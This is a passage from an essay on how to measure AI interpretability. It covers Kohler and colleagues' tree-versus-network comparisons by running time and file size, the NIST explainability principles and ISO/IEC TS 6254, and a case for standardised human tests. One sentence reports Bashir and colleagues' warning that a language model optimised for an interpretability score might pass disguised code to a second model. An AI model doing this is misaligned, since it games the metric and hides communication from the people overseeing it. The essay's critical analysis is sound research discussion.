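Which type of policy scored as more interpretable depended on the measure. Trees ran faster than small neural networks because a tree uses only one branch for each decision, but neural networks could have smaller file sizes than trees with a similar number of parameters. The best balance of performance and interpretability also varied by task. A small network achieved it in a moon-landing task, and a tree did in the game Pong.

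Kohler and colleagues recruited no participants. They compared their results with earlier user studies, which had found trees easier to understand than models based on equations, and with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. The running times agree with the user studies, and the file sizes agree with Lipton's argument. This is weak confirmation, because either result would have matched something in the literature. They also found that small networks with worse scores took longer to verify formally, but that compares two computational measures.

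A computer's effort can differ greatly from a person's. One of their programs controls a car that has to climb out of a valley. It calculates three sums from the car's position p and velocity v, the first of which is

0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575,

and takes the action with the highest sum. At a position of −0.5 and a velocity of 0.01, the sums are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car accelerates to the right. A computer does this almost instantly, but most people would need pen and paper.

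File size is a flawed measure of interpretability because changing the name "pedestrian" to "p" throughout a program makes it smaller but harder to read. Kohler and colleagues' programs all use generic names for their inputs, so this doesn't distort their comparison, but meaningful names could never improve a program's score on their measure.

Both measures are easy to run and repeat, and anyone with the programs and one computer could compare any two programs. It is still unclear how closely the results would reflect human understanding. Kohler and colleagues have released some of their programs, so other researchers could show a sample to people and check whether either measure predicts how well those people anticipate a program's next action.

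### What formal standards require

The two most relevant formal standards documents don't settle what to measure. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues. Under its principles, a system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs. The explanations should be meaningful to their intended users and correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

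The second and third principles resemble comprehensibility and faithfulness, so the document separates two claims that authors often merge. It sets no formula, test data or pass mark for any of the four principles, so if two companies both said they followed them, a customer would still not know whose explanations were better.

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025 as a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. It describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods can meet those aims during a system's life. This should help a company choose a method, but the specification provides no common score for comparing the results.

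NIST also has a general framework for managing AI risks. Stan and colleagues suggest that organisations could meet its expectations by tracking the coverage and stability of explanations and setting thresholds for alerts. Each organisation would choose its own thresholds, so the same result might trigger an alert at one company but not at another.

### One standard measure or several

With a single agreed measure, authors could no longer pick whichever measure favoured their system, and outsiders could recalculate published results, as they already do for accuracy. Even an imperfect measure might expose systems that nobody can use.

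People need different things from the same system. A tree with hundreds of branches may suit a rejected loan applicant, who follows only one of them, but be too large for an auditor, who needs them all. Kohler and colleagues' two measures rank trees and networks differently for much the same reason, and their average would not describe either person's experience.

A fixed measure also becomes less informative once developers optimise for it. Bashir and colleagues warn against training systems to raise their score, because the first language model might pass disguised code to the second, which would raise the score but make the descriptions useless to people. Similarly, a limit on file size would encourage short, meaningless names.

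Standardising the tests seems better than settling on one overall score. Researchers could agree to use the same data, to give people the same few tasks, such as predicting a system's decisions and finding planted faults, and to publish every result. An applicants' group and an auditor could then weight the same results differently. Automatic measures could help to screen systems if researchers keep checking them against results from new participants.

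Developers could also game tests with human participants. A system that approves every loan is the easiest to predict, so the results would have to be reported next to the system's accuracy. But to get more people to find the faults planted in a working system, a developer would usually have to give them more useful explanations.
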